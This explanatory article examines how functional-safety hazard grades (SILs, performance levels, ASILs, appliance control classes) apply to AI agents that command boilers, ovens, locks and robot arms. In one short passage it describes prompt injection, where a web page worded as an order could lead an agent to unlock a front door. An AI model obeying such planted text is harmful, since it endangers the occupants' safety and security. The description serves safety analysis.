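# Hazard classification for deciding which physical actions AI agents may control

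## What changes when an AI agent commands physical equipment?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that can hurt people when its controls go wrong, and with the systems that prevent such harm. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly and how often it could hurt people, then use the grade to decide how reliable the protection must be. They developed these methods for controllers programmed in advance, such as a thermostat or the start-up sequence of a chemical plant.

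An AI agent is a different kind of controller. It is built on a language model, and it chooses and issues its own sequence of commands to reach a goal. Agents can now control actuators, the parts that turn a command into physical change, such as valves, motors, heaters and locks. The *Model Context Protocol* documentation page for Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation program, explains how to connect ChatGPT or Claude to a house so that the app can control the devices in it. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) write in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that general-purpose models have an "astonishing ability" to run robots, but that the more versatile machines remain "glitchy". Can engineers use their existing hazard grades to decide which of these actuators an agent may command?

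### The basic terms

Most of the terms come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard on functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the main definitions. It is the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report, and its text is identical.

Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. In a heating system, the hot water under pressure is a hazard for as long as the system runs. If the water overheats and a pipe bursts and scalds someone, the burst is the hazardous event and the scald is the harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

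The equipment under control is the machine, apparatus or plant itself, and its control system is separate. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, quotes the standard's definition of a control system as one that responds to signals from the equipment or from an operator, and generates output signals that make the equipment operate as desired. On that definition, an agent that runs a boiler is part of the control system, and the boiler is the equipment under control.

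The technical report doesn't define "safe state", but the term clearly means a condition of the equipment in which the hazard cannot cause harm. Writing for the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia in the 1990s, Brazendale, an engineer at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gave the examples of a motor without power and a valve that has opened to relieve pressure.

None of this guarantees zero risk. IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and the level of risk people tolerate varies. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that society accepts a different level of risk from a commercial aircraft than from the same aircraft in military use, and that the Wright brothers accepted more risk than passengers would today.

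The standard's wording may change soon, since the current edition dates from 2010. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the new definitions, adds terms for artificial intelligence. Voting on the first part of the new edition had closed by 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

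### Control functions and safety functions

A gas boiler contains two devices that respond to temperature. One is the ordinary thermostat, which works in a loop. A sensor measures the water on its way to the radiators, and the burner fires when the water is cooler than the setting and stops when the water reaches that setting. Tower Hamlets Council's *Wall mounted gas flue boiler*, a leaflet for residents, recommends a setting of about 80°C in homes whose hot-water tank has a separate thermostat. Holding the water at that temperature is a control function, which is a function that makes equipment do its ordinary job.

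The boiler's overheat cut-out has its own sensor and does nothing during normal operation. If the thermostat sticks and the water gets too hot, the cut-out shuts off the gas to the burner before the water boils. The boiler then stays locked out until somebody presses a reset button, ideally after finding the cause. The cut-out performs a safety function, which IEC 61508 defines as a function intended to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". Here that event is overheating water, so the cut-out doesn't protect against other hazards, such as carbon monoxide from a blocked flue.

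Stored hot water tanks have a further layer of protection. For a tank with no open vent, the Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* (2017) describes three controls meant to keep the water from ever passing 100°C. A thermostat holds the water at around 60°C. If it fails, a cut-out that does not reset itself stops the heating. If the cut-out also fails, a relief valve opens, normally at no more than 90°C.

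In some older British homes, the thermostat on the immersion heater, an electric element inside a hot-water cylinder, had no backup. The Electrical Safety Council (2008), a safety charity, described the death of a ten-month-old girl after one of these thermostats failed. Boiling water discharged into the cold-water tank, the tank collapsed, and scalding water poured onto her as she slept. HSE issued a safety alert, *Scalding risk from domestic hot water systems* (2008), after two such fatal incidents within four years. It identified the main cause as tank supports that did not extend across the whole base, so the failed thermostat was only one of the causes. The coroner in the girl's case thought that up to 3.5 million homes could have a similar fault, while HSE expected serious incidents to be extremely rare. Both can be right, and the engineering definition of risk includes both the terrible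 severity of these incidents and their low probability.

HSE's advice also illustrates engineers' preferred order for reducing risk. IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. A sound base makes the tank safer by design. A cut-out independent of the thermostat is a protective device, and functional safety belongs at this step. The alert's list of warning signs (a bubbling cylinder, hot water from the cold tap) is information, which helps only if somebody is awake to notice the signs. An instruction telling an agent to leave the oven off when nobody is home resembles a warning label more than a cut-out, because it works only if the model follows it.

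HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for sites that handle dangerous substances, calls for protective systems that are independent enough of the control system that a single fault does not disable both. According to the same guidance, a controller that nobody relies on for safety can still degrade safety if it fails often, because each failure may place a demand on the protection, meaning that the safety function has to act. No cut-out works every time, and standards grade the required dependability in four safety integrity levels. An agent that sent the boiler towards overheating once a week would place demands on its cut-out far more often than a thermostat that sticks once in twenty years.

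A temperature-sensing cut-out works the same way whether a worn contact or a mistaken command overheats the water, but only while the agent cannot change the cut-out's setting or press its reset button.

### Random and systematic failure

The worn contact is a random hardware failure, and the mistaken command is a systematic one. Random hardware failures come from physical wear. Engineers cannot predict when a given relay will stick, but they can measure how often relays of that type do. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design, the software or the procedures, and engineers can remove it only by changing one of these. Brazendale's examples include a specification mistake, a combination of inputs the designer did not foresee, and wrong data from an operator.

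Duplicating a part greatly reduces the risk from random failure. If two cut-outs each fail on one demand in a hundred, and the failures are independent, they fail together on one demand in ten thousand. Duplication may not help at all against a systematic fault, such as a wrong specification, because both copies contain the same fault and fail at the same time.

Inadequate specification was the most common primary cause in HSE's analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems. According to a trade-press article, *60% of control system accidents `are waiting to happen`*, it was the primary cause in 44% of them, followed by changes made after commissioning (20%), design and implementation (15%), operation and maintenance (15%), and installation and commissioning (6%). The sample is small and old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis unchanged from the 1995 edition, though HSE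 held that the lessons still applied.

An agent's wrong command is best classed as a systematic failure, because no component has worn out and an identical new server would run the same model with the same faults. The classification is not quite exact, because IEC 61508 ties a systematic failure to its cause "in a deterministic way", and a language model may give the wrong command on one run and the right one on the next.

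### From a sentence to a relay

Suppose someone remarks to Home Assistant's voice assistant that the house is freezing, and a relay then switches the heating on. Home Assistant's developer documentation describes most of the steps between the remark and the relay.

1. The program sends the sentence to a language model, together with instructions and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the model can call, and Home Assistant's *LLM* describes the set of tools as the means by which a model controls devices or answers questions about the home.
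2. The model produces either a reply for the user or a tool call, a short structured message with the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the call might be the general command HassTurnOn with the name of the heating relay. According to Home Assistant's *Built-in intents*, this command "turns on a device or entity", which the arguments can pick out by name, by area or by type.
3. Home Assistant checks the arguments against a schema, a description of which arguments the tool accepts and in what form.
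4. An integration, the software that links Home Assistant to a particular make of device and so does the work of a driver, translates the call into a signal that the device accepts. The device energises the relay, the contacts close, and the boiler receives a request for heat.
5. The result, or an error message, goes back to the model, which may call another tool. The sample code in the documentation allows up to ten such rounds before the final reply.

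The schema check in the third step tests the form of a command. A target temperature sent as a number will pass whether it is 19 or 90, unless the schema also sets limits. HassTurnOn doesn't indicate hazard either. If the relay fed a fan heater instead of a lamp, only the name in the command would differ. Tools can carry four notes for the model about their behaviour, none of which concerns injury. One marks whether a tool is "destructive", meaning that it can change or remove something that already exists.

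Most of the limits come from the user's settings. The ordinary set of tools covers only devices the user has exposed to voice assistants. Another set, for administrators, can "perform any action". By default, a connected app can use every set, and the read-only option is off. Claude asks for permission before using a tool, unless the user has chosen to always allow it.

Notice where the boiler's cut-out sits. It is inside the boiler, beyond the relay, and none of the five steps touches it.

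### How an agent differs from a programmed controller

An AI agent can close the same relay as an ordinary heating timer, but its behavior is harder to test. An engineer can write down every condition under which the timer will switch the heating on and test each one. This isn't possible with an agent because, although its list of tools is finite, the requests it can receive are unlimited. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) presented this flexibility as the feature's appeal when it was new, since users no longer had to worry about the exact command sentence and could combine several commands in one. This is a real gain, and it may even improve safety. A timer will heat an oven in an empty house exactly as programmed, whereas an agent could check first whether anybody is home.

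When an AI agent commands equipment, the step from request to command depends on how a model interprets ordinary language. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* warns that without a good written description, the model cannot recognize that a script (a stored sequence of actions) exists or determine when to use it. An agent can also act without a request. Nous Research's *Home Assistant Integration* describes an agent that subscribes to changes in device state and responds as they happen, so a sensor reading can start a chain of commands.

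Language models also usually draw their words from a probability distribution, so the same request in the same house can lead to different tool calls on different days. One successful test is strong evidence that a timer's program will work again under the same conditions, but it is weaker evidence for an agent, so engineers have to estimate how often the agent succeeds.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' text warns that continuously improving a model undermines the evidence for its safety, because its behaviour drifts further from what engineers tested. The warning is about models that keep learning, but a household agent raises a similar problem whenever the supplier replaces the model behind it. The new model may be better on average, but the owner of the oven may never hear of the change. A fifth of HSE's incidents came from changes after commissioning, but the owners of that equipment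 at least had the means to know that something had changed.

Finally, text from outside can steer an agent. A language model receives both instructions and information as text, so it may treat something it reads as an instruction. For example, Home Assistant's agents can use outside tools such as web search, and a web page may contain a sentence worded as an order to unlock the front door. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A thermostat isn't exposed to it, because no temperature reading can rewrite its program. Engineers who analyse a boiler controller seldom have to consider whether someone has forged its sensor readings.

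### Five devices

Five devices, four in a home and one in a laboratory, cover a wide range of hazards.

| Device | Actuator | What a wrong command could lead to | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Relay or dimmer | A fall on dark stairs | On or off, in most rooms |
| Door lock | Motor that moves the bolt | An intruder gets in, or an occupant cannot get out | Depends on the emergency |
| Oven | Heating element | A burn or a fire | Off |
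| Gas boiler | Gas valve and burner | Overheated water, a scald or a burst | Gas off |
| Laboratory robot arm | Joint motors and gripper | A crushed hand or a chemical spill | Usually stopped |

A home's door lock has no single position that is safe for every fault. It should be locked during a burglary but unlocked from the inside during a fire. The robot arm has a milder form of this problem. HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as removing power, from active ones, which keep the equipment safe only while something continues to work. Cutting the power is appropriate when the arm is about to hit somebody, but it would make the arm drop an open flask of acid if the gripper opens when the power stops.

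Small error rates also add up quickly for the arm. Rachman and colleagues consider a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, and so makes 100 mistakes a day. How many of those mistakes would hurt someone depends on what the arm is holding and who is standing beside it.

For each device, we need to decide whether the agent may command the actuator at all and, if so, what safeguards must stand between them. The safeguards can change the decision about whether to allow control. On severity alone, the boiler seems like the last device in the house to let an agent control, since gas and hot water under pressure can kill. But if the agent can only request heat, an independent cut-out stands between its commands and boiling water. The oven seems less dangerous, but its thermostat can hold 200°C exactly as designed while a plastic tray melts inside, and no part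 of an ordinary oven detects the tray.

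## How do safety standards turn severity into a required level of protection?

Under IEC 61508, the required level of protection depends on how far a safety function must reduce a risk to make it tolerable. Risk depends on probability as well as severity, so two identical boilers that could scald someone equally badly may need cut-outs of different dependability if one is in a family kitchen and the other in a locked outbuilding. Part 5 of the standard, IEC's guide to choosing the levels, lists severity of injury as one factor in tolerable risk, along with the number of people in danger and the frequency and duration of their exposure. Engineers normally also aim for a lower risk where a failure could hurt members of the public, as in a private home, than where it could hurt only employees.

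### The risk graph

A common tool is the risk graph, a branching diagram that leads from a few rough judgements to a required level of protection. According to *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)*, the approach comes from a German publication, DIN V 19250, and usually has four parameters. For the boiler's overheat cut-out, an engineer would answer four questions.

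1. Consequence: how bad would the harm be? A burst hot-water pipe could cause a serious burn or a single death. That is far worse than a bruise, and far less than an explosion that kills dozens.
2. Exposure: how much of the time is somebody in the danger zone? In the kitchen, several hours a day.
3. Avoidance: could that person notice the danger and get clear? Somebody at the sink might hear the pipes banging, but somebody asleep in the next room probably wouldn't.
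4. Likelihood: how often would the water overheat if the cut-out did not exist? That depends mostly on the thermostat.

The answers on consequence, exposure and avoidance determine which branches to follow to a row, and the answer on likelihood determines the column. The result can be no special requirement, one of the four SILs, or, in the most extreme case, a warning that a single electronic protection is not enough. In the standard's example graph, each step down in likelihood lowers the result by one level.

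An agent mainly affects the likelihood. Putting one in charge of the burner doesn't change how hot the water is or how busy the kitchen is, but it may change how often the water starts to overheat. When estimating that likelihood, an engineer can allow for some risk reduction from a good ordinary controller, though IEC 61508 limits how dependable the engineer may claim the controller is.

### The four levels in numbers

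Each SIL stands for a range of failure probabilities, which engineers express as PFDavg or PFH. PFDavg is the average probability that the safety function fails when it is needed. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The ranges below come from IEC 61508, as reproduced in guidance from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. The everyday equivalents give the upper limit of each range.

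| SIL | PFDavg, for rare demands | Failures on demand | PFH, for frequent or continuous demands | Dangerous failures over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Fewer than 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Fewer than 1 in 11 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Fewer than 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Fewer than 1 in 110 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Fewer than 1 in 1,100 years |
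| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Fewer than 1 in 11,000 years |

The scale stops at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ because the IEC considers these the best that a relatively complex single system can currently achieve.

The right column depends on how often the safety function has to act. PFDavg applies in low demand mode, where the function has to act no more than once a year. PFH applies in high demand mode, where it has to act more often, and in continuous mode, where it acts all the time, as when it holds a robot arm below a set speed.

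The threshold is one demand a year because, at that rate, the two columns permit about the same number of accidents. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10⁴, and each PFH range is the PFDavg range beside it divided by 10⁴.

The boiler shows what happens on either side of the boundary. Suppose, for illustration, that people would tolerate one burst per boiler in 10,000 years, and that the thermostat sticks once in twenty years. As Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains, the required PFDavg in low demand mode follows from the demand rate and the tolerable rate of hazardous events:

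PFDavg = tolerable rate ÷ demand rate = 0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002

The cut-out may fail on one demand in 500, which falls within SIL 2.

Now suppose that an agent sends the same boiler towards overheating once a week. The PFDavg formula no longer applies, and using it with 52 demands a year would wrongly give about two in a million, well beyond SIL 4. When demands are rare, a worn-out cut-out can stay broken for months, and an engineer may find and repair it before the thermostat sticks. With weekly demands, the next one almost certainly comes before the repair. The burst rate is then the rate at which the cut-out fails, so the required PFH is 0.0001 a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is SIL 3. The agent's errors have raised the requirement by a whole level, although the scald is no worse than before.

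The calculation is also valid only while the demand rate stays constant. In their slides for The 61508 Association, *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, Wiggins and Hume point out that a system that learns in use may change how often it places demands on its protection, so the original assumptions hold only for a limited time.

### A level belongs to a safety function

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, not to a system or any part of one, according to Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, which reprints an explanation from IEC. For example, a sensor, some logic and a gas valve must all work together to shut down a boiler when it overheats, and the SIL applies to the whole chain. Manufacturers advertise "SIL 2" relays and sensors, but it is a mistake to describe a boiler or a hazard as SIL 2.

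The label on the relay means only that the relay can support safety functions up to SIL 2. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* adds that this is not enough to achieve the level. A suitable relay gives no protection if it is wired to the wrong terminals. To check whether a function meets its target, ABB looks at the failure figure, the arrangement of the hardware and the precautions against systematic failure.

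A single boiler also has several safety functions. One shuts off the gas if the flame goes out, since unburnt gas could otherwise fill the room and explode. This function may need a different SIL from the overheat cut-out, even if both close the same valve. The people who analyse the application choose the level for each, because IEC 61508 doesn't prescribe one.

A SIL applies to a safety function that guards against a particular hazardous event, so a boiler has no single SIL that would show whether an agent may control it. To decide that, people would have to list the hazardous events that the agent's commands could lead to, then check whether a safety function of the right level covers each one. Some events will have no safety function. An ordinary door lock, for example, has nothing to stop it from opening for a burglar on command, so no SIL applies to that hazard, however serious the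 burglary.

### Performance levels and the robot arm

Other industries have their own versions of these grades. The two most similar to the SIL are the performance levels for machinery and the automotive safety integrity levels. Household appliances have software classes, and the US military standard MIL-STD-882E also takes into account how much control the software has.

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related controls of machines, has five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e. Its risk graph has only three parameters, each with two settings. Severity is either slight or irreversible injury, exposure is either rare or frequent, and avoidance is either possible under certain conditions or hardly possible. *From risks to requirements* (Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues, 2015) sets out the graph as a table.

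| Severity | Avoidable, seldom exposed | Avoidable, often exposed | Hardly avoidable, seldom exposed | Hardly avoidable, often exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight injury | a | b | b | c |
| Irreversible injury | c | d | d | e |

Levels b and c correspond to SIL 1, d to SIL 2 and e to SIL 3, while a is below SIL 1.

The laboratory robot arm, for example, might have a safety function that stops it when a hand enters its working area. The arm is strong enough to crush fingers, so the injury is irreversible. A technician swaps sample racks beside it all day, so exposure is frequent. The stop function needs level d if the arm moves slowly and in plain view, because she can usually pull her hand away, and level e if it moves fast or starts without warning, because she can't. Putting an agent in control could strengthen the case for level e even at moderate speeds, because the arm's movements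 may be harder to predict than those of a fixed program the technician has watched for a month.

The laboratory can also change the inputs. A guard that the technician seldom opens reduces her exposure, which lowers the requirement for the slow arm from d to c. A weaker motor that can only bruise her lowers it to b, even if she is exposed as often as before. Dropping a flask of acid is a separate hazardous event and needs its own rating. A splash can blind someone and can hardly be avoided, so a function that keeps the gripper closed during a power cut would need level d even if people seldom stood nearby.

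The graph has no separate parameter for the probability of the harmful event. Malm and colleagues explain that the method either treats the event as certain or includes its probability in the exposure setting. The robot that Rachman and colleagues imagined, which makes a hundred mistakes a day, would therefore get the same level as one that makes a single mistake a year. Malm and colleagues reported that the edition due in 2016 would add a probability parameter, which could lower the result by one level but never below level a. An engineer would find it hard to justify that reduction for an agent with no track record.

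### Cars and the grade called QM

For cars, ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. Engineers derive the level from severity, exposure and controllability, which is the ability of the driver or others to prevent the harm. Functions that fall below A are graded QM, for "quality management", and the standard requires nothing for them beyond a competent manufacturer's ordinary quality control.

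The following grades apply at the highest severity, where an injury may well be fatal.

| Exposure | Simply controllable | Normally controllable | Difficult to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | QM | QM | A |
| Low | QM | A | B |
| Medium | A | B | C |
| High | B | C | D |

Every grade is one step lower for injuries that people will probably survive and two steps lower for light or moderate injuries, but never below QM. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives unintended airbag deployment as a typical ASIL D hazard and rates the loss of both rear lights as ASIL A.

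The same possible death can thus lead to any grade from QM to D, whereas in the machinery graph an irreversible injury always leads to at least level c. Only the car standard lets a low probability cancel out a high severity. This difference matters for agents because, under the car standard, an agent could control a dangerous device without special protection if harm were unlikely enough or people could easily prevent it. But controllability depends on somebody being present and alert. Abbaspour and colleagues expect some systems to move to higher ASILs as automation leaves drivers less able to help, and when a household agent runs the oven at noon, there may be nobody home to intervene.

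### How far can the grades be trusted?

Assessors who rate the same hazard often disagree. *Risk estimation studies in the context of a machine control function* (Hietikko, Malm and Alanen, 2011) reports that different groups reached different risk estimates for the same safety-related function of a machine. In the larger experiment by Malm and colleagues, 17 assessors rated nine hazards from a single robot cell. Two specialists had judged that one of these hazards, a robot dropping a product, needed level e, but only two of the 17 assessors agreed. Six chose b, and the answers covered every level from a to e. The failure rate permitted at level a is at least a hundred times the rate permitted at level e.

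The assessors in the robot experiment had less information than a real project would provide, and Malm and colleagues blamed this for the spread in ratings for the dropped product. The errors leaned towards caution, with most ratings at or above the specialists' level. In a parallel experiment on mobile work machines, people typically rated all nine cases in about 40 minutes. The easier a description was to read, the more often their ratings under ISO 13849 matched the published ones (a correlation of 0.90).

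Some engineers reply that the exact grade matters less than what people do about the hazard. Malm and colleagues quote the technical report ISO/TR 14121-2, which states that "risk assessments are not scientific exercises" and that resources are better spent on reducing risk. They only partly agree, because a wrong grade can lead to a machine that is dangerous or needlessly expensive. Another remedy is for an industry to agree on levels in advance, so that the decision isn't left to individual assessors. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods* lists one such approach, the "minimum SIL" of a Norwegian oil and gas guideline, among the accepted methods. This works well for equipment that many companies use in the same way, but it would be harder for an agent that might connect to any combination of devices.

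The categories are also coarse. Each SIL covers a tenfold range, and the machinery graph puts a lost fingertip in the same row as a crushed skull. Assessors tend to choose the more serious setting. In the work-machine experiment, they chose irreversible injury in 133 of 166 ratings. Malm and colleagues observe that for nearly any hazard, a good analyst can find a scenario, however improbable, in which somebody dies. This will be even easier with an agent that can combine devices freely.

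IEC sets the boundaries conservatively. If a case at the worst edge of every category still meets the risk target, nearly all real cases will be safer than the target, because very few are at the worst edge of every category. This leads to some unnecessary protection. *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL Determination* (2014) describes how companies can reduce it by screening cases with the risk graph first, then applying layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to the ones that matter. In LOPA, engineers estimate how often the initiating fault occurs and multiply this by the failure probability of each independent protection.

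Conservative boundaries help only if somebody has checked them against the application. Omron's *What Factors Should I Take Into Account* warns that the example figures in IEC 61508 may not give adequate safety and that users have to calibrate the graph themselves. In the two experiments by Malm and colleagues, only 13% of all ratings were SIL 1 under IEC 62061, a second machinery standard with finer categories, against 42% at the equivalent levels under ISO 13849. When Malm and colleagues moved the boundaries in the IEC 62061 table without changing the assessors' answers, the share at SIL 1 rose to 43%. As far as the standards and studies here show, no one has published a calibration for homes with AI agents, so an engineer who used a factory's risk graph for a kitchen would be guessing at the boundaries.

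A deeper objection concerns software, whose failures are all systematic. IEC concedes that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard still allows a manufacturer to claim the target failure rate for a safety function after meeting all the requirements, which for software are largely prescribed methods of specification, design and testing. Nobody has measured whether "SIL 3 software" meets the SIL 3 target of less than one failure in 1,100 years. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* explains that the term is shorthand for software built with methods suitable for a SIL 3 function.

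Defenders of the standard can fairly say that its methods were never presented as measurements. The methods come from industrial experience and judgement, and the alternative, counting only hardware failures and ignoring the software, would be worse. IEC's 2025 draft of the next edition also separates more clearly the SIL that a function requires from the "systematic capability" that its parts achieve, meaning the confidence that they are free enough of systematic faults. Still, the argument depends on long experience with a particular way of building software. Developers build AI by very different methods from those that conventional standards recommend, as IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) notes, and this leaves a gap that other safety arguments must fill. Whether such arguments could ever be made for an agent is a separate question from whether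 the levels make sense for the cut-out behind it.

### When nothing has failed

Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue that an AI component given the lowest grade, QM, can still cause a serious accident, and that engineers too often treat the grade as permission to stop examining the component.

Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. An AI perception system decides whether the car is on one. Suppose the system mistakes a similar road near a motorway for the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car follows a wrongly computed path out of its lane and into another vehicle. The researchers rated the severity as life-threatening but probably survivable, the exposure as low and the situation as normally controllable. Under ISO 26262 this combination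 gives QM. The reason they recorded was that the driver remains responsible for using the feature in the right place, although the car's offer gives the driver grounds to believe that this is the right place.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but no component in this scenario has broken, and the software may run exactly as its developers wrote it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. It requires a further assessment of the remaining risk whenever injury is possible and the event is not controllable in general. Abbaspour and colleagues then derive requirements for the "QM" component, including that it combine satellite positioning, camera and radar, and request a safe state within a tenth of a second if its confidence falls below 0.80.

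The example shows how a correct grade can mislead someone who takes it as a statement about overall safety. Similarly, the thermostat in the oven that holds 200°C over a plastic tray could meet SIL 4, and the tray would still burn. The example doesn't prove ISO 26262 wrong, because QM covers only malfunctions. It also can't show how often QM components cause accidents, because it is hypothetical and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high.

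## What may a remote command do to a household appliance?

Product standards settle much of the hazard classification in advance, so a company that makes washing machines doesn't have to work through a risk graph for every hazard. The two most important series, both from the IEC, are IEC 60730, which covers automatic controls such as the thermostats, timers and burner controllers inside appliances, and IEC 60335, which covers whole appliances. Part 1 of IEC 60335, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (sixth edition, 2020), gives the general requirements and states that a separate "part 2" for each type of appliance supplements or modifies them.

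IEC 60335 has had rules on remote commands since 2006. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2013) added requirements for remotely actuated functions to IEC 60730, and the scope of the next edition, IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2022), mentions control by computer or smartphone.

### Classes A, B and C

IEC 60730 classifies control functions by how much safety depends on them. The fault tolerance in the table comes from the testing company Intertek (2026), and the examples come from *IEC/UL 60730 Functional Safety for Home Appliances*, a guide by the chipmaker Renesas.

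| Class | Role | Examples | Faults it must tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety does not rely on it | Room thermostat, lighting controller, timer | No functional safety evaluation |
| B | Prevents unsafe operation | Washing-machine door lock, thermal cut-out | Any single fault |
| C | Prevents special hazards, such as an explosion | Burner control, thermal cut-out for sealed equipment | A first fault and then a second |

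A washing machine's door lock keeps people's hands away from the spinning drum. As a class B control, it must keep doing so after a single fault, such as a relay contact that has welded shut, and engineers insert faults to check that it does. A burner control shuts the gas valve if the flame goes out. As a class C control, it must still do so after a second fault, which according to Intertek requires either two channels or a single reliable channel with independent monitoring.

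The class depends on the kind of hazard, not on exposure or the frequency of demands. Intertek notes that IEC 60730-1 doesn't explicitly require a risk assessment, though the standard for a particular appliance may. Classifying by kind of hazard avoids the disagreements among assessors that Malm and colleagues found with their robot cell, but it also means that a bad controller doesn't change the class. In the earlier calculation, an agent that sent a boiler towards overheating every week raised the required SIL of the cut-out by one level, whereas the cut-out's class under IEC 60730 would stay the same.

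An agent fits only class A. It can do the work of a room thermostat, a lighting controller or a timer, because nobody relies on those for safety. It shouldn't replace a door lock or a burner control. For classes B and C, assessors examine how the developers wrote, tested and versioned the software, and Intertek says manufacturers must also control firmware versions in production. The owner of a household agent may not learn that the supplier has replaced its model.

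Class A doesn't mean harmless, though. A timer that starts an oven belongs to class A, and the tray inside can still catch fire.

Some of the five devices have no class in the IEC 60730 or IEC 60335 series. The lock in the table is the kind that holds a washing machine shut. IEC (2015), the IEC 60730 standard for appliance door locks, excludes locks for security access, so it doesn't cover a front door. IEC 60335-1 excludes light fittings, which have their own standard, and a laboratory robot arm isn't a household appliance. The two series are most useful for the oven and the boiler.

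### What happens if the software alone fails?

Microchip's *Software Classes* defines Class B software as software that prevents hazards when something other than the software has failed, and Class C as software that prevents hazards without the help of any other protective device.

Class B and class C software differ in what happens when only the software fails. If the software is class B, nobody gets hurt, because the hazard needs another fault as well. For example, an oven might have a program that cuts the power when the thermostat sticks. If only the program crashes, the thermostat still holds the temperature. If the software is class C, its failure is enough to create the hazard. A burner program that crashes with the gas valve open and no flame lets gas into the room, and nothing else closes the valve.

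IEC 60335-1 once used these two terms as well. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Guidelines for implementation of IS 302 (Part 1):2024 /IEC 60335-1:2020* (2024) lists their deletion among the changes between India's 2008 standard and its replacement, which adopts IEC's 2020 text. The distinction remains in Annex R, which covers software and has separate tables for general and specific faults, corresponding roughly to the old classes B and C. Much of the rest of the annex covers how developers specify, design, code and validate the software.

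The same test works for an agent, although IEC didn't write it for one. Suppose the agent gives a wrong command to an appliance that is working properly. The boiler passes because its thermostat limits the water temperature however long the agent asks for heat. The oven with the plastic tray inside fails, and so does the front door lock.

### Commands from out of sight

The general rules on remote commands come from IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), an amendment to the 2001 edition of IEC 60335-1. The amendment defines remote operation as control by a command that "can be initiated out of sight" of the equipment. For example, the command may arrive over a telephone or data network, or as a sound.

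The words "can be" mean that somebody who stands in front of an oven and speaks to a voice assistant is still using remote operation, because the same command could come from upstairs. An infrared handset doesn't count by itself, though it may be part of a larger system that does.

Suppose an agent tries to heat the oven at noon while the owner is at work. Four rules apply.

1. Somebody must already have set a control on the oven to remote operation by hand, and the oven must show visibly that it is in this mode.
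2. The oven can't start until it has a running time. IEC gives ovens as the example here, since a washing machine stops by itself at the end of its cycle and an oven doesn't.
3. The oven's own controls take priority over remote ones, so anybody in the kitchen can overrule the agent.
4. The oven must have a stop switch that is easy to see and reach.

Appliances that can run continuously without causing a hazard, such as fans, refrigerators and storage water heaters, are exempt from all of these rules except the one giving local controls priority. Motor drives for doors and gates also need no stop switch. That exemption is reasonable for a committee concerned with injury and fire, but it shows that these rules have little to do with burglary.

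The first rule is the most useful one against a mistaken agent, because no message over the network can turn a knob. But the amendment doesn't limit how long the setting lasts, so an owner could switch the oven to remote operation in January and leave it there all year. Similarly, the second rule sets no maximum running time, and an agent can order another run when one ends. None of the four rules limits the temperature or requires the sender to know what is in the oven.

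The amendment does show that IEC had considered hazards like the plastic tray. When engineers test the electronics of an appliance that is off or on standby against electrical disturbances, the appliance must stay off or, if it starts, must not malfunction dangerously. A note explains that people leave small appliances plugged in, put flammable things on heating appliances, and put objects near machines they don't expect to start. An agent's command creates the same danger, but the test doesn't protect against it because the electronics are working correctly when they carry out the command.

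IEC has published two more editions since the one this amendment changed, so the current wording may differ. At least one of the rules remains in the 2020 edition. Local controls must always take priority over remote communication, according to *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, a guide from the testing company UL Solutions.

### Hobs, heaters and smart plugs

Individual products can have stricter limits. Many electric hob and oven manuals warn that the appliance isn't meant for use with an external timer or a separate remote-control system. Many radiant heater manuals warn against using any device that switches the heater on automatically, because a heater that is covered or in the wrong place could start a fire.

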